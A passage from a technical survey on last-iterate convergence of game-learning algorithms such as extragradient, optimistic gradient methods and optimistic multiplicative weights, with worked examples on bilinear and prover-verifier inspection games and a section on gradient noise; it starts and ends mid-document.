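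For the outer loop, they proved that each change of reference lowers the summed KL divergence from the original game's equilibrium by at least the KL divergence between the new solution and the old one. The solutions can therefore stop moving only at an equilibrium. The result extends from matrix games to sequential games with hidden information, such as poker, but the inequality assumes the players solve each transformed game exactly.

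In practice, training resets the reference before the inner game has fully converged, and the timing of the resets affects how training converges. For f = xy with μ = 1 and η = 0.5, the table shows the factor by which plain GDA multiplies the distance to the equilibrium between resets.

| Steps between resets | Distance multiplied by |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.12 |
| 2 | 1.06 |
| 3 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.63 |
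| Unlimited | 0.71 |

Resetting the reference at every step gives plain GDA, because the penalty's gradient is zero at the reference. Resetting every two steps still diverges. Resetting every five steps cuts the distance by about 9% per step.

Ren and colleagues report the same sensitivity in larger games. With a hand-tuned, fixed penalty weight, the methods they studied often converge slowly, oscillate or stagnate. They instead choose the reference and adjust the weight during training. For their family of regret-matching algorithms, they prove a best-iterate rate of O(1/√T) and last-iterate convergence without a rate.

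### Magnetic mirror descent

Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria, and Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, put the penalty into the update instead of the reward. Their method, magnetic mirror descent, keeps each new strategy close to both the previous strategy and a reference that they call the magnet. If q(a) is the current payoff of action a, the update for probabilities is

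πₜ₊₁(a) ∝ [πₜ(a) · ρ(a)^(μη) · e^(ηq(a))]^(1/(1 + μη)).

For unconstrained parameters θ with magnet ζ and loss gradient g, it is

θₜ₊₁ = (θₜ + μηζ − ηg)/(1 + μη).

Both players update at the same time, and each computes one gradient per step, as in GDA.

With the magnet at zero, the second formula multiplies the pair (x, y) on f = xy by (1 + iη)/(1 + μη), so the squared distance changes by a factor of (1 + η²)/(1 + μη)² per step. If η ≤ μ/L², where L bounds how quickly the gradients change, the general theorem of Sokota and colleagues guarantees that the divergence from the regularised equilibrium shrinks by a factor of at least 1 + μη per step. On f = xy, where L = 1, the factor above meets this rate exactly when η ≤ μ, so the condition is tight here.

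With a fixed magnet, magnetic mirror descent converges to the shifted equilibrium. Sokota and colleagues tried to remove the shift by either lowering μ during training or letting the magnet trail behind the current strategy. They compared both variants on small games, including two simplified forms of poker, with counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), the standard poker algorithm, whose guarantee covers its average strategy. The last iterates of both variants approached equilibrium and matched or beat CFR, though an improved version called CFR+ did best. In Leduc poker, magnetic mirror descent reached an exploitability of about 0.08 in fewer than 1,000 iterations, while the method of Perolat and colleagues had needed 200,000.

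These results are experimental, and existing theory does not fully explain them. *NashDreamer* (2026) reports that no convergence proof is known for magnetic mirror descent when the trainer switches the magnet or lowers the penalty, although regularised Nash dynamics has one. In *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games*, Cai and colleagues point out that the fastest regularised methods set μ according to the planned number of steps and guarantee convergence only at the final step. Lowering the penalty gradually gives a guarantee at every step, but the known rate is slower, about T^(−1/4).

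### Anchoring

Anchoring pulls every step towards the starting point z₀, with a weight that fades as training goes on. Yoon and Ryu (2021), in *Accelerated Algorithms for Smooth Convex-Concave Minimax Problems*, combined it with EG. With the same field G as in Popov's proof and βₜ = 1/(t + 2), one step is

w = zₜ + βₜ(z₀ − zₜ) − ηG(zₜ)
zₜ₊₁ = zₜ + βₜ(z₀ − zₜ) − ηG(w)

With βₜ = 0, this is ordinary EG. If the weight were a constant β, the method would behave like regularisation with a fixed reference. On f = xy, the players would settle at a fraction β/√(β² + η²) of their starting distance from the equilibrium. As βₜ fades, this error shrinks towards zero.

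Yoon and Ryu proved that in any smooth convex-concave game without constraints, the squared gradient norm of the last iterate satisfies

‖G(zₜ)‖² ≤ C · L² · ‖z₀ − z⋆‖² / (t + 1)².

The constant C is 260 for a fixed step size of 1/(8L), and a slowly decreasing step size lowers it to about 27. They also proved that no gradient method in a broad class, including those with simultaneous or alternating updates, can improve on the order 1/t². Earlier work had added anchoring to plain simultaneous GDA, without a trial step. The last iterate converged, but its squared gradient norm fell more slowly than 1/t.

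The proof tracks the quantity

Vₜ = Aₜ‖G(zₜ)‖² + Bₜ⟨G(zₜ), zₜ − z₀⟩,

where Aₜ grows like t² and Bₜ like t. Yoon and Ryu showed that Vₜ never increases. As in Popov's proof, ⟨G(zₜ), zₜ − z⋆⟩ is never negative, so the second term is at least −Bₜ‖G(zₜ)‖ · ‖z₀ − z⋆‖. A gradient norm much larger than 1/t would make the t² term outweigh this and push Vₜ above its starting value.

The rate concerns the gradient norm, and a small gradient doesn't always mean that the players are near the equilibrium. In the game σxy, the gradient norm is σ times the distance, so players in a game with σ = 0.001 have a tiny gradient even when they are far away. The gradient norm does control how much a player can gain by deviating, because convexity and concavity give

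f(x, y′) − f(x′, y) ≤ ⟨G(z), z − z′⟩ ≤ ‖G(z)‖ · ‖z − z′‖.

Within a bounded region, the duality gap therefore falls at least as fast as 1/t. Yoon and Ryu prefer the gradient norm partly because a trainer can measure it directly, while the duality gap can be hard to measure.

On f = xy, anchoring makes EG slower. With η = 0.1, plain EG is at 0.7% of its starting distance from the equilibrium after 1,000 steps, and anchored EG is at 1%. After 10,000 steps, plain EG has essentially reached the equilibrium, while anchored EG is still at 0.1%. Anchoring helps when the interaction is weak. On 0.1xy, with the same step size, plain EG is still at 61% of its starting distance after 10,000 steps, while anchored EG is at about 0.6%. A game with many variables usually mixes strong and weak interactions, and the weak ones determine the worst-case rate.

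Multiplying the anchored update on f = xy by t + 2 helps to explain these numbers. The quantity (t + 1)zₜ follows the EG update almost exactly, except that each step adds roughly another z₀. For small step sizes, the anchored point is therefore nearly the running average of plain EG's iterates. Early iterates keep some weight in this average, which slows convergence when EG converges quickly, but averaging cancels the rotation when EG barely converges.

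Yoon and Ryu's theorem assumes that the strategies are unconstrained, so it doesn't directly apply when they are probabilities. Cai and colleagues cite later versions of the method that handle constraints, including some that compute only one gradient per step.

### Playing the running average

The reduction of Cai and colleagues makes the averaging explicit. Each player runs a learning algorithm privately and plays only the average of that algorithm's strategies. At step t, a player does the following:

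1. Take the next strategy xₜ from the private algorithm without playing it.
2. Play the average x̄ₜ of x₁, …, xₜ and observe the payoff gradient ūₜ.
3. Compute uₜ = t · ūₜ − (u₁ + … + uₜ₋₁) and give it to the private algorithm as feedback.

On f = xy, the minimiser observes the gradient ȳₜ, the average of the maximiser's private strategies so far. Step 3 then computes t · ȳₜ − (y₁ + … + yₜ₋₁) = yₜ, which is the gradient the private algorithm would have received if both players had played their private strategies openly. The private strategies are therefore the same as in the original algorithm, and the strategies the players actually play are their running averages. Any guarantee for the average iterate of the original algorithm thus applies to the last iterate of the new one at every step.

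The reduction requires each player's payoff to be linear in its own strategy and linear in the joint strategy of its opponents. Two-player matrix games satisfy this condition, and so do networks of players in which each linked pair plays a matrix game. In such games, the payoff gradient against an opponent's average strategy equals the average of the gradients against its past strategies, so the subtraction in step 3 recovers the missing gradient.

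The subtraction can fail in other convex-concave games. Suppose that the minimiser's objective contains the term x⁴/4, whose gradient is x³, and that its first two private strategies are 0 and 1. At step 2 it plays 0.5 and observes a gradient of 0.125 from this term. Step 3 gives 2 × 0.125 − 0 = 0.25, but the true gradient at x = 1 is 1, so the private algorithm would receive incorrect feedback. Cai and colleagues list this as a limitation, since EG and OGDA converge in general smooth convex-concave games.

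The choice of private algorithm still matters. Simultaneous GDA with a fixed step size would fail on the unconstrained game xy because its average diverges. OGDA would work, but after 1,000 steps at η = 0.1 its average is at 1% of the starting distance from the equilibrium, while its last iterate is at 0.6%. Averaging is more useful for optimistic multiplicative weights (OMWU), whose last iterate can converge extremely slowly in some matrix games.

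Cai and colleagues applied the reduction to OMWU and obtained a last-iterate guarantee that depends only logarithmically on the number of actions. For two players with payoffs between 0 and 1 and step size 1/2, neither can gain more than 2(ln d₁ + ln d₂)/T by deviating after T steps, where d₁ and d₂ are their numbers of actions. With 1,000 actions each, this bound is about 0.003 after 10,000 steps. The earlier last-iterate bounds with the same 1/T dependence grew polynomially with the number of actions.

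The recovery in step 3 multiplies any error in the observed gradient by t. Players who see only the payoff of the action they sampled must estimate the gradient, so Cai and colleagues have them repeat the t-th strategy for a number of rounds proportional to t⁴ to make the estimate accurate enough. This slows the guaranteed rate to about T^(−1/5).

The recovery also assumes that the opponents play running averages. If an opponent does something else, the computed gradient may not correspond to any strategy it used. Cai and colleagues suggest that each player track its own regret and switch to a standard no-regret algorithm if the regret grows faster than log T, which cannot happen when everyone follows the method.

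The running average of a list of probabilities is another list of the same size, so deploying it takes no extra resources. With neural networks, the reduction would apply only if the players mixed over whole networks. The "last iterate" would then be the mixture of all past verifiers, with the storage requirements described earlier.

### Negative step sizes

Shugart and Altschuler call their own schedule a slingshot, and it avoids the three classes of step sizes that fail on bilinear games. In the first of every two steps, the minimiser moves normally with step size h while the maximiser moves backwards, against its own gradient. In the second step they swap roles. On f = xy, the first step is

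x₁ = x₀ − hy₀
y₁ = y₀ − hx₀

and the second is

x₂ = x₁ + hy₁ = x₀ − hy₀ + hy₀ − h²x₀ = (1 − h²)x₀
y₂ = y₁ + hx₁ = y₀ − hx₀ + hx₀ − h²y₀ = (1 − h²)y₀.

Over each pair of steps, the terms proportional to h cancel, and the players move straight towards the equilibrium by a fraction h² of their remaining distance. With h = 0.1, 1,000 steps (500 pairs) leave 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%, of the starting distance. With h = 1, the players reach the equilibrium exactly after two steps.

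In the inspection example, take p = 0.9 and q = 0.7 with an effective step of 0.1. The verifier's normal step raises p to 0.92, while the prover's backward step raises q to 0.74, so the prover hides the flaw more often where the verifier is checking. The verifier then steps backward to p = 0.896, and the prover steps forward to q = 0.698. The players are farther from the equilibrium after the first step, but after the second both probabilities are 1% closer to 1/2 than at the start.

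Shugart and Altschuler explain this as cooperation between the players. In a bilinear game, the two steps together equal one gradient descent step of size h² on ½‖∇f‖², so both players are in effect minimising the same function. Shugart and Altschuler can therefore use the best known step-size schedules for ordinary minimisation. When the largest singular value of the payoff matrix is ten times the smallest, reducing the distance to equilibrium by a factor of ten takes up to about 230 steps with the best constant h, but about 30 with a varying h. They proved that no first-order method has a better worst case on bilinear games.

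The exact cancellation is a problem in other convex-concave games because, where f is locally linear in x, a forward step and an equal backward step return x to where it started, so the players may never move on. For the general case, Shugart and Altschuler therefore leave out one of the backward steps. In each pair of steps, one player, chosen by a coin flip, moves backward and then forward, while the other moves forward once and then waits.

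This leaves a net forward movement, but convergence on f = xy is much slower. Averaged over the coin flip, the squared distance is multiplied by 1 − h²/2 + h⁴/2 every two steps. With h = 0.1, the root-mean-square distance after 1,000 steps is still 29% of its starting value.

The guarantee for smooth convex-concave games is also weaker. For h below 1/(3L), the average over the run of the expected squared gradient norm is at most

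2‖z₀ − z⋆‖² / (h²(1 − 3Lh)T)

after T pairs of steps. Some step in the run must therefore have a small expected gradient, and so does a step picked at random, but the bound doesn't cover the last one. Shugart and Altschuler leave the last iterate as an open question, although they consider such a result plausible. They do prove that the last iterate converges if the game is also strongly convex-concave. A trainer who can compute exact gradients could record the gradient norm and keep the checkpoint where it is smallest, which is easier than measuring exploitability at every checkpoint.

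The method depends on the division into a minimiser and a maximiser, since the two must use different step sizes at the same iteration. Yoon and Ryu's anchored method works without this division for any smooth monotone vector field G, meaning one that satisfies ⟨G(z) − G(z′), z − z′⟩ ≥ 0 for all z and z′. Shugart and Altschuler show that no choice of real step sizes makes updates of the form z − ηG(z) converge for all such fields.

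The backward steps also have to be coordinated. A team that trains both the prover and the verifier can impose the schedule on both, but if someone else trains the prover, they have no reason to take steps that make its loss worse.

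## How fast does the last iterate converge, and when is the average still better?

A convergence rate depends on how the error is measured, and the usual measures can disagree by orders of magnitude. In the game σxy, as seen with anchoring, the gradient norm at distance r from the equilibrium is σr, which is much smaller than r when σ is small. The duality gap is also proportional to σ. If each player may deviate to any point within distance D of the equilibrium, the gap lies between σDr and √2·σDr.

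Extragradient (EG) barely moves the players when σ is tiny, so for any number of steps there are games in which their distance to the equilibrium has hardly changed. No convergence bound on that distance can therefore use one constant for all games of a given size. Such bounds do exist for the duality gap and the gradient norm, because in the games where progress is slowest, both are small even far from the equilibrium.

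Some theorems bound the squared gradient norm, which makes the rate look faster because a 1/T rate for the squared norm is the same as a 1/√T rate for the norm.

### The last iterate of extragradient is slower than its average

The averaged iterates of EG have a duality gap of order 1/T. Golowich and colleagues proved in 2020 that the last iterate's gap is of order 1/√T in smooth convex-concave games, and that this rate can't be improved. Ignoring constants, reaching a gap of 0.01 takes about 100 steps for the average and 10,000 for the last iterate, while reaching 0.001 takes about 1,000 steps for the average and a million for the last iterate.

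The proof of the upper bound starts from the fact that the squared gradient norms over the whole run sum to at most a constant, so at least one of the first T steps has a gradient norm of at most order 1/√T. Golowich and colleagues showed that the norm cannot grow much after that step, which extends the guarantee from the best iterate to the last.

The lower bound applies to methods that repeat one fixed linear update on bilinear games. On σxy, such a method multiplies x + iy by the same complex number at every step. This number is 1 − η²σ² + iησ for EG and a polynomial in iσ for every method in the class. The polynomial must equal 1 at σ = 0, because the gradients are then zero and the players don't move. If its degree is k, its absolute value can't fall far below 1 for small σ, so the strategies always shrink slowly when the interaction is weak.

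For EG on σxy, the hardest interaction strength σ depends on the number of training steps T. After T steps, the gradient norm is about σ·e^(−η²σ²T/2) times the starting distance from equilibrium. This is largest at σ = 1/(η√T), where it is about 0.61/(η√T) times the starting distance. The gradient is smaller for larger σ because the players get closer to equilibrium in T steps, and for smaller σ because the same distance produces a smaller gradient.

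For η = 0.1 and T = 10,000, the hardest game is 0.1xy, the earlier example in which the last iterate of EG was still at 61% of its starting distance. The average is at about 0.6% of that distance, because the players have circled the equilibrium about 16 times and their positions nearly cancel. Averaging doesn't have the same weakness at small σ, because the average's distance is roughly 1/(ησT) and its gradient norm, which is σ times that distance, is about 1/(ηT) for any σ.

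The difference is just as large with constants included. The table shows how many steps EG needs to bring the gradient norm below a target in every game σxy with σ up to 1, starting at distance 1 from the equilibrium with η = 0.5.

| Target gradient norm | Last iterate | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 150 | 40 |
| 0.01 | 15,000 | 400 |
| 0.001 | 1,500,000 | 4,000 |

The general theorem gives a much weaker guarantee because it requires a step size of at most 1/(30L), where L bounds how quickly the gradients change. With L and the starting distance both equal to 1, it guarantees a gap of 0.01 only after about 72 million steps.

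A method can converge faster than 1/√T by changing its update over time. The running average does this, and so does anchored EG, whose last iterate reaches a gap of order 1/T on unconstrained problems. Golowich and colleagues also proved that only decaying the step size of EG is not enough. A repeating cycle of k different step sizes counts as one fixed update of degree k, which weakens the lower bound by a factor of k. The bound therefore does not rule out faster convergence with long schedules like those Shugart and Altschuler used.

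### Later work removed the extra assumptions

Golowich and colleagues assumed that the strategies are unconstrained and that the second derivatives of f also change smoothly. They believed the second assumption was necessary for a 1/√T rate but left the question open. *Extragradient Method* (2021) proves the rate without that assumption. Its title gives the rate as O(1/K) for K steps, but for the squared gradient norm, so the two rates agree.

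Rates for constrained problems were proved later. If an equilibrium lies on the boundary of the allowed set, the gradient there can still point outwards, so its norm need not approach zero. *Tight Last-Iterate Convergence of the Extragradient and the Optimistic Gradient Descent-Ascent Algorithm* (Cai, Oikonomou and Zheng, 2022) therefore uses the tangent residual, which leaves out the part of the gradient that points out of the allowed set. It proves that this residual never increases under EG, and that a slightly modified version of the residual never increases under the optimistic gradient method (OGDA). As a result, the last iterate of both methods has a gap of order 1/√T for any convex constraints and a constant step size. This matches the lower bound, which also extends to OGDA.

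Their first proof, which they later simplified, used a polynomial identity in 27 variables that they found by computer search. They also found that the duality gap can rise from one step to the next, even in simple bilinear games, so a temporary rise in exploitability during an EG run is not evidence that the run is failing.

### Exponential convergence and the constant behind it

EG shrinks the distance to the solution of xy by a fixed factor per step. This is consistent with the 1/√T lower bound because the game in the bound can depend on the number of steps T. On a fixed game, the error falls exponentially as training continues, but for any T there is a game in which that decay has hardly begun after T steps.

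On σxy with a small step size η, EG needs about 4.6/(η²σ²) steps to reduce its distance from the equilibrium by 90%. At η = 0.1, that is 460 steps for σ = 1 and 4.6 million for σ = 0.01. The average is closer to the equilibrium at first. At this step size, the last iterate overtakes it after about 900 steps for σ = 1 and about 145,000 for σ = 0.1. In a game with many variables, the smallest nonzero singular value of the payoff matrix determines when the last iterate overtakes the average.

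Constraints make the analysis harder because players can reach the boundary. Wei and colleagues proved that OGDA still converges exponentially in any bilinear game whose allowed strategies form a polytope, a region with flat sides, such as the set of probability vectors of a given length. Their condition, saddle-point metric subregularity, requires in effect that the incentive to move grows at least in proportion to the distance from the set of equilibria. The equilibrium need not be unique. They also constructed a bilinear game with a curved feasible set in which OGDA does not converge exponentially.

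Each step multiplies the error by 1 − c, where c depends on the payoffs and the constraints. Cai and colleagues (2022) point out that 1/c can be exponentially large in the number of variables. Until T is comparable to 1/c, the 1/√T bound is more useful. A trainer usually doesn't know c.

### Why optimistic multiplicative weights can be very slow

Optimistic multiplicative weights (OMWU) has a better guarantee than OGDA for its average in matrix games, where each player mixes over a finite list of actions. Both averages have a gap of order 1/T, but the bound for OMWU grows only logarithmically with the number of actions. Wei and colleagues also proved that OMWU's last iterate converges exponentially if the equilibrium is unique, again with a constant that depends on the game.

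*Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games Requires Forgetful Algorithms* (Cai, Farina and colleagues, 2024) shows that a better analysis cannot remove this constant. For any small δ, the paper constructs a two-action game in which OMWU still has a constant duality gap after about 1/δ steps. Therefore, a bound that depends only on the number of actions and T cannot shrink to zero as T grows.

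Their game can be read as a variant of the inspection example. The prover hides a flaw in A or B, and the verifier has time for one of two tests, which catch the flaw with these probabilities:

| | Test 1 | Test 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw in A | 1/2 + δ | 1/2 |
| Flaw in B | 0 | 1 |

For δ = 0.01, the equilibrium has the prover using A about 99% of the time and the verifier using test 1 about 49.5% of the time. The verifier then catches 50.5% of flaws. If both players start at 50%, OMWU goes through three stages:

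1. The verifier moves towards test 2 because it always catches flaws in B. The prover responds by moving to A.
2. With the prover almost always in A, test 1 becomes the better test, but only by about δ per step. The verifier needs on the order of 1/δ steps to return to 50%. During this time A is much safer than B for the prover, so A builds up a large lead in accumulated payoff.
3. Once the verifier uses test 1 more than half the time, the prover would do better in B. But OMWU chooses strategies from accumulated payoffs, and erasing A's lead takes on the order of 1/δ steps. The verifier keeps moving towards test 1 in the meantime.

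At η = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the log-odds of test 1 can rise by only about 0.001 per step in the second stage, so raising its probability from 27% to 50% takes at least 1,000 steps. In Cai and colleagues' simulation with this δ, the prover's probability of using B sometimes fell below e⁻⁵⁰, and they used 1,000 digits of precision to track it.

Almost all of the danger to the verifier comes from the third stage. If the verifier uses test 1 with probability 0.3, it catches a prover that adapts 50.3% of the time, almost as often as at equilibrium. If it uses test 1 with probability 0.7, the prover moves to B and the verifier catches it only 30% of the time. The two verifiers are about equally far from the equilibrium, but the second is about 100 times as exploitable.

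OGDA avoids the problem because it projects the strategy back to the allowed range after each step. Once the prover always uses A, further evidence for A changes nothing, so the prover can start switching to B as soon as B becomes better. A method that uses the same squared penalty but projects accumulated payoffs is as slow as OMWU. Cai and colleagues call the slow methods non-forgetful. Their theorem covers optimistic follow-the-regularised-leader with several standard regularisers at a constant step size. They conjecture that decreasing step sizes don't help, and a simulation with adaptive steps showed the same cycling.

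They connect this to an old puzzle in poker, which is why regret matching⁺ performs far better in practice than plain regret matching although the two have similar regret guarantees. Regret matching⁺ resets negative regrets to zero. It corresponds to projected gradient descent, while plain regret matching corresponds to a non-forgetful method.

### OMWU nevertheless converges

Orabona proved in June 2026 that the last iterate of OMWU converges to an equilibrium in every smooth convex-concave game over probability distributions. The proof assumes that the step size is below 1/(3L) and that every action starts with positive probability. Previous proofs applied only to bilinear games with a unique equilibrium, or to starting points close to a solution.

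Popov's argument for OGDA infers an equilibrium when the players stop moving. This inference doesn't work directly for OMWU, which multiplies probabilities, so a probability near zero hardly changes even when the player should use that action more. Orabona ruled out such false stops by showing that, at any point the players keep returning to, no unused action is better than the ones in use. He found this argument with the help of ChatGPT and documented the process in an appendix.

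His theorem gives no rate, so it is compatible with the 2024 result. OMWU eventually converges on every fixed game, but for any number of steps there is a game on which it has not yet come close to equilibrium. The same is true of EG on σxy if error is measured by distance to equilibrium, but for OMWU it is also true of the duality gap.

Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues (2026), in *When and Why is Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Slow?*, identified where the time goes. They studied matrix games with a unique equilibrium in which every action has positive probability, and tracked the players' accumulated payoffs. An energy function of these totals differs from the KL divergence to the equilibrium only by a constant. Expanding the update for small steps shows that OMWU lowers this divergence by about

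(η²/2) · V

per step, where V is the variance of each player's payoffs across its own actions, weighted by their current probabilities and summed over both players. Plain MWU raises the divergence by the same amount.

For a player with two actions, the variance is p(1 − p) times the squared difference between the two actions' payoffs. In the original inspection example at p = q = 0.6, with η = 0.1, the divergence falls by about 10⁻⁴ per step. In the second stage of the hard game, the prover almost never uses B, so its variance is nearly zero. The verifier's variance is at most δ²/4 because the two tests are almost equally good against A. With δ = 0.01, the divergence falls by only about 10⁻⁷ per step.

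OMWU can therefore be slow when the equilibrium itself is close to the boundary. If δ now stands for the smallest probability in the equilibrium, the bound of Lazarsfeld and colleagues implies that the KL divergence shrinks exponentially over a time scale of about e^(1/δ) steps, and they proved that this dependence on δ is the best possible in general. Ignoring constants, this is about 22,000 steps for δ = 0.1 and more than 10⁴³ for δ = 0.01. The original inspection example has δ = 1/2, so OMWU avoids this slowdown there.

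Keeping the best checkpoint can give a polynomial convergence rate. In two-action games, Cai and colleagues (2025) proved a best-iterate rate of T^(−1/6) for the duality gap, and Lazarsfeld and colleagues improved it to about T^(−1/2). But a checkpoint picked at random has no polynomial rate, so good checkpoints can be rare.

Strategies with a small gap can also be far from the equilibrium. For example, the verifier that uses test 1 with probability 30% is almost unexploitable, but it is 20 percentage points from the equilibrium. Lazarsfeld and colleagues proved that in some games every iterate over a long run stays far from the equilibrium in KL divergence and in total variation, which is half the summed absolute difference in probabilities.

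### Other results from 2026

Three more results give fast last-iterate convergence, each with constants that depend on the game.

Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence Rates for Optimistic Learning in Harmonic Games*, extended exponential convergence to games with many players. In a harmonic game, the gains and losses from single-player deviations cancel at every combination of actions, after suitable weighting. The inspection example satisfies this because, at every combination of actions, one player would gain by switching places exactly what the other would lose by switching. The theorem covers optimistic and extragradient versions of follow-the-regularised-leader. It assumes a non-degeneracy condition but does not require a unique equilibrium. For a subclass in which players interact in pairs, they also proved that plain follow-the-regularised-leader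 moves away from the equilibrium at a geometric rate.

*Why Last-Iterate Scale-Invariant Regret Matching Converges Linearly?* (Li and Huang, 2026) studies IREG-PRM⁺, a version of regret matching with no step size to tune. The method divides each player's accumulated regrets by their norm, so the norm acts as the inverse of a step size. The paper proves that in every two-player zero-sum matrix game, the norm grows to a finite limit and the last iterate converges to a single equilibrium.

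The exponential rate holds only near a unique equilibrium, and only if the limiting step size is small enough relative to the payoffs. In 216 random games, all 184 with a numerically clear limit met the step-size condition, and the predicted rate matched the measured one almost exactly. The growth of the norm also tracks the duality gap. In two small poker games, monitoring progress this way took 126 and 64 times fewer best-response computations than checking at every step, although the proof covers only matrix games.

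Fasoulakis, Markakis and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics*, analysed a multiplicative-weights method that takes a large trial step, to a strategy close to a best response to the opponent's current strategy, and then a small real step. The duality gap falls geometrically until the players reach an approximate equilibrium, and the method then converges to the exact equilibrium if it is unique. The method matched or beat OGDA in their experiments and appears to be forgetful. However, it is not a no-regret method, so a player using it against an arbitrary opponent has no guarantee about its average payoff.

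### Summary of rates

The table gives rates for the duality gap unless it names another measure. The constant in each exponential rate depends on the game and can be very small. All rates assume exact gradients.

| Method | Average | Last iterate | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDA | 1/√T | None; can spiral outwards | Convex-concave, bounded strategies, step size of order 1/√T |
| MWU | 1/√T | None; moves away from equilibria that use every action | Matrix games, step size of order 1/√T for the average |
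| EG | 1/T | 1/√T, the best possible for a fixed update | Smooth convex-concave, any convex constraints, small constant step size |
| OGDA | 1/T | 1/√T; also exponential in bilinear games on polytopes | As for EG |
| Anchored EG | No separate result | 1/T | Smooth convex-concave, no constraints |
| OMWU | 1/T in matrix games | Converges, but with no rate that covers all games of one size | Smooth convex-concave over probabilities, small constant step size |
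| OMWU, unique equilibrium | 1/T | Exponential in KL divergence | Matrix games |
| OMWU, playing its running average | 1/T for the private strategies | 1/T | Matrix games, both players use the method |
| Optimistic follow-the-regularised-leader | No separate result | Exponential | Harmonic games, non-degeneracy condition, suitable regulariser |
| IREG-PRM⁺ | Converges, by its regret guarantee | Converges; exponential near a unique equilibrium | Matrix games; the exponential rate also needs a small enough limiting step size |
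| FLBR-MWU | No no-regret guarantee | Exponential | Matrix games; a unique equilibrium to reach it exactly |

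## Do the guarantees survive noise and neural networks?

The rates in the last table assume exact gradients, a game that stays the same throughout training, and a convex-concave loss. Neural network training usually violates all three. Its gradients come from mini-batches, small random samples of the data, and the resulting noise can keep extragradient (EG) from converging even on f = xy.

### Noise that grows with the strategies

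Suppose half of the training examples have loss 2xy and the other half have loss zero. The average loss is xy, but the gradient from one random example is either twice the true gradient or zero. EG needs two gradients per step, and the table shows the possible outcomes if it draws a new example for each.

| Example for the trial step | Example for the real step | Effect | Squared distance multiplied by | At η = 0.1 |
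|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2xy | 2xy | EG with a doubled step | 1 − 4η² + 16η⁴ | 0.9616 |
| Zero | 2xy | GDA with a doubled step | 1 + 4η² | 1.04 |
| Either | Zero | No movement | 1 | 1 |

The first two rows each occur a quarter of the time and the last occurs half the time. On average, each step therefore multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium by 1 + 4η⁴. This factor is above 1 for every step size, so the players drift outwards. The trial step helps only if it uses the same interaction as the real step, and here that happens in only half of the steps in which the players move.

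Chavdarova, Fleuret and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing Noise in GAN Training with Variance Reduced Extragradient*, proved that this can happen in larger games. In their example, each player has many variables and each training example involves only one variable from each player. EG with independent mini-batches diverges whenever a batch contains at most half of the dataset. If a batch contains 10% of the data, the squared distance grows by a factor of about 1 + 0.08η² per step, compared with 1 + 0.1η² for GDA, so EG barely improves on GDA. Even with a penalty of strength ε added to the game, EG still diverges for every step size above ε.

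An older theorem by Juditsky and colleagues guarantees that the averaged iterates of EG converge even with independent samples. Chavdarova and colleagues explain that the theorem assumes bounded strategies and bounded noise, whereas the noise in their game grows with the strategies. The strategies in the inspection example are probabilities, which are bounded, so the theorem covers the averaged iterates there.

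### Using the same sample twice

A simple fix is to use the same training example for the trial and real steps. In the case above, the players then take a full EG step half of the time and stay put otherwise, which multiplies the squared distance by 1 − 2η² + 8η⁴ on average. The table gives the root-mean-square distance after 1,000 steps at η = 0.1, as a multiple of the starting distance.

| Method | Distance after 1,000 steps |
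|---|---|
| GDA, one random example per step | 20,000 |
| EG, a new example for each gradient | 1.2 |
| EG, the same example for both gradients | 0.00006 |
| EG, exact gradients | 0.007 |

Mishchenko, Kovalev and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting Stochastic Extragradient*, proposed using the same sample for both steps of EG. They justified this with the proximal point method, which EG approximates. An EG step that uses one sample throughout is close to a proximal step on the game defined by that sample, while one that uses two different samples generally isn't close to a proximal step on any game. Their analysis requires the game defined by each sample, not just the average game, to be monotone, which for a min-max problem means convex-concave.

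In a test on a bilinear game with a random 200 × 200 matrix, same-sample EG was the only method that didn't diverge when noise remained at the equilibrium. Reusing a sample usually adds little overhead.

### Noise that remains at the equilibrium

Reusing the sample removes the outward drift, but the players may still not reach the equilibrium. In the example above, the noise disappears when x and y are zero. More often, individual samples still push the players in different directions at the equilibrium, and these pushes cancel only on average.

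Hsieh, Iutzeler and colleagues (2020), in *Explore Aggressively, Update Conservatively*, studied f = xy with random noise of variance σ² added to one player's gradient. The expected squared distance r² then follows

new r² = (1 − η² + η⁴) · r² + (1 + η²) · η²σ².

EG's inward pull is of order η², but so is the noise. With a constant step size, they balance at

r² = σ² · (1 + η²)/(1 − η²).

For small η, the players therefore stay about σ from the equilibrium regardless of the step size. In ordinary minimisation, gradient descent's pull is of order η, so a smaller step size leaves a smaller error. Hsieh and colleagues proved that on f = xy no step-size schedule, even a decaying one, brings the expected squared distance to zero. Using the same sample for both steps doesn't change the formula. The optimistic method (OGDA) has the same problem because its inward pull is also of order η².

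In the inspection example, suppose each player estimates its gradient from 100 rounds per step, and the verifier learns after each round where the flaw was. The verifier scores a round +1 if the flaw was in A and −1 if it was in B, then takes the mean. Near the equilibrium this estimate has a standard deviation of 0.1, which corresponds to σ = 0.05 for each player once the payoff is rescaled to xy. The verifier's probability p then typically stays about 0.05 away from 1/2, so a prover that knows p gets up to about 55% of its flaws through. Lowering the learning rate doesn't reduce this error, and halving it requires 400 rounds per step.

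If the game is strongly convex-concave with constant μ, smaller steps help again. Mishchenko and colleagues show that noise then adds at most 3ησ²/μ to the expected squared distance from the equilibrium, and this bound shrinks with the step size η. The regularisation methods described earlier should therefore tolerate noise better than plain EG, although they must still remove the shift they cause in the equilibrium.

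### A large trial step and a small real step

Hsieh and colleagues proposed using a step size γ for the trial step and a smaller η for the real one. On f = xy the squared distance is multiplied by

(1 − ηγ)² + η²

at each step, so for small η the inward pull is of order ηγ. The noise is still of order η², because it reaches the players mainly through the real step. Reducing η alone therefore weakens the noise more than the pull.

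| Trial step γ | Real step η | Steps to cut the distance to a tenth, without noise | Distance at which noise keeps the players |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 22 | 1.29σ |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 1,840 | 1.00σ |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 96 | 0.26σ |
| 0.5 | 0.005 | 920 | 0.08σ |

To reach the equilibrium itself, the trainer has to shrink the real step during training. Hsieh and colleagues require three sums over the run to behave as follows:

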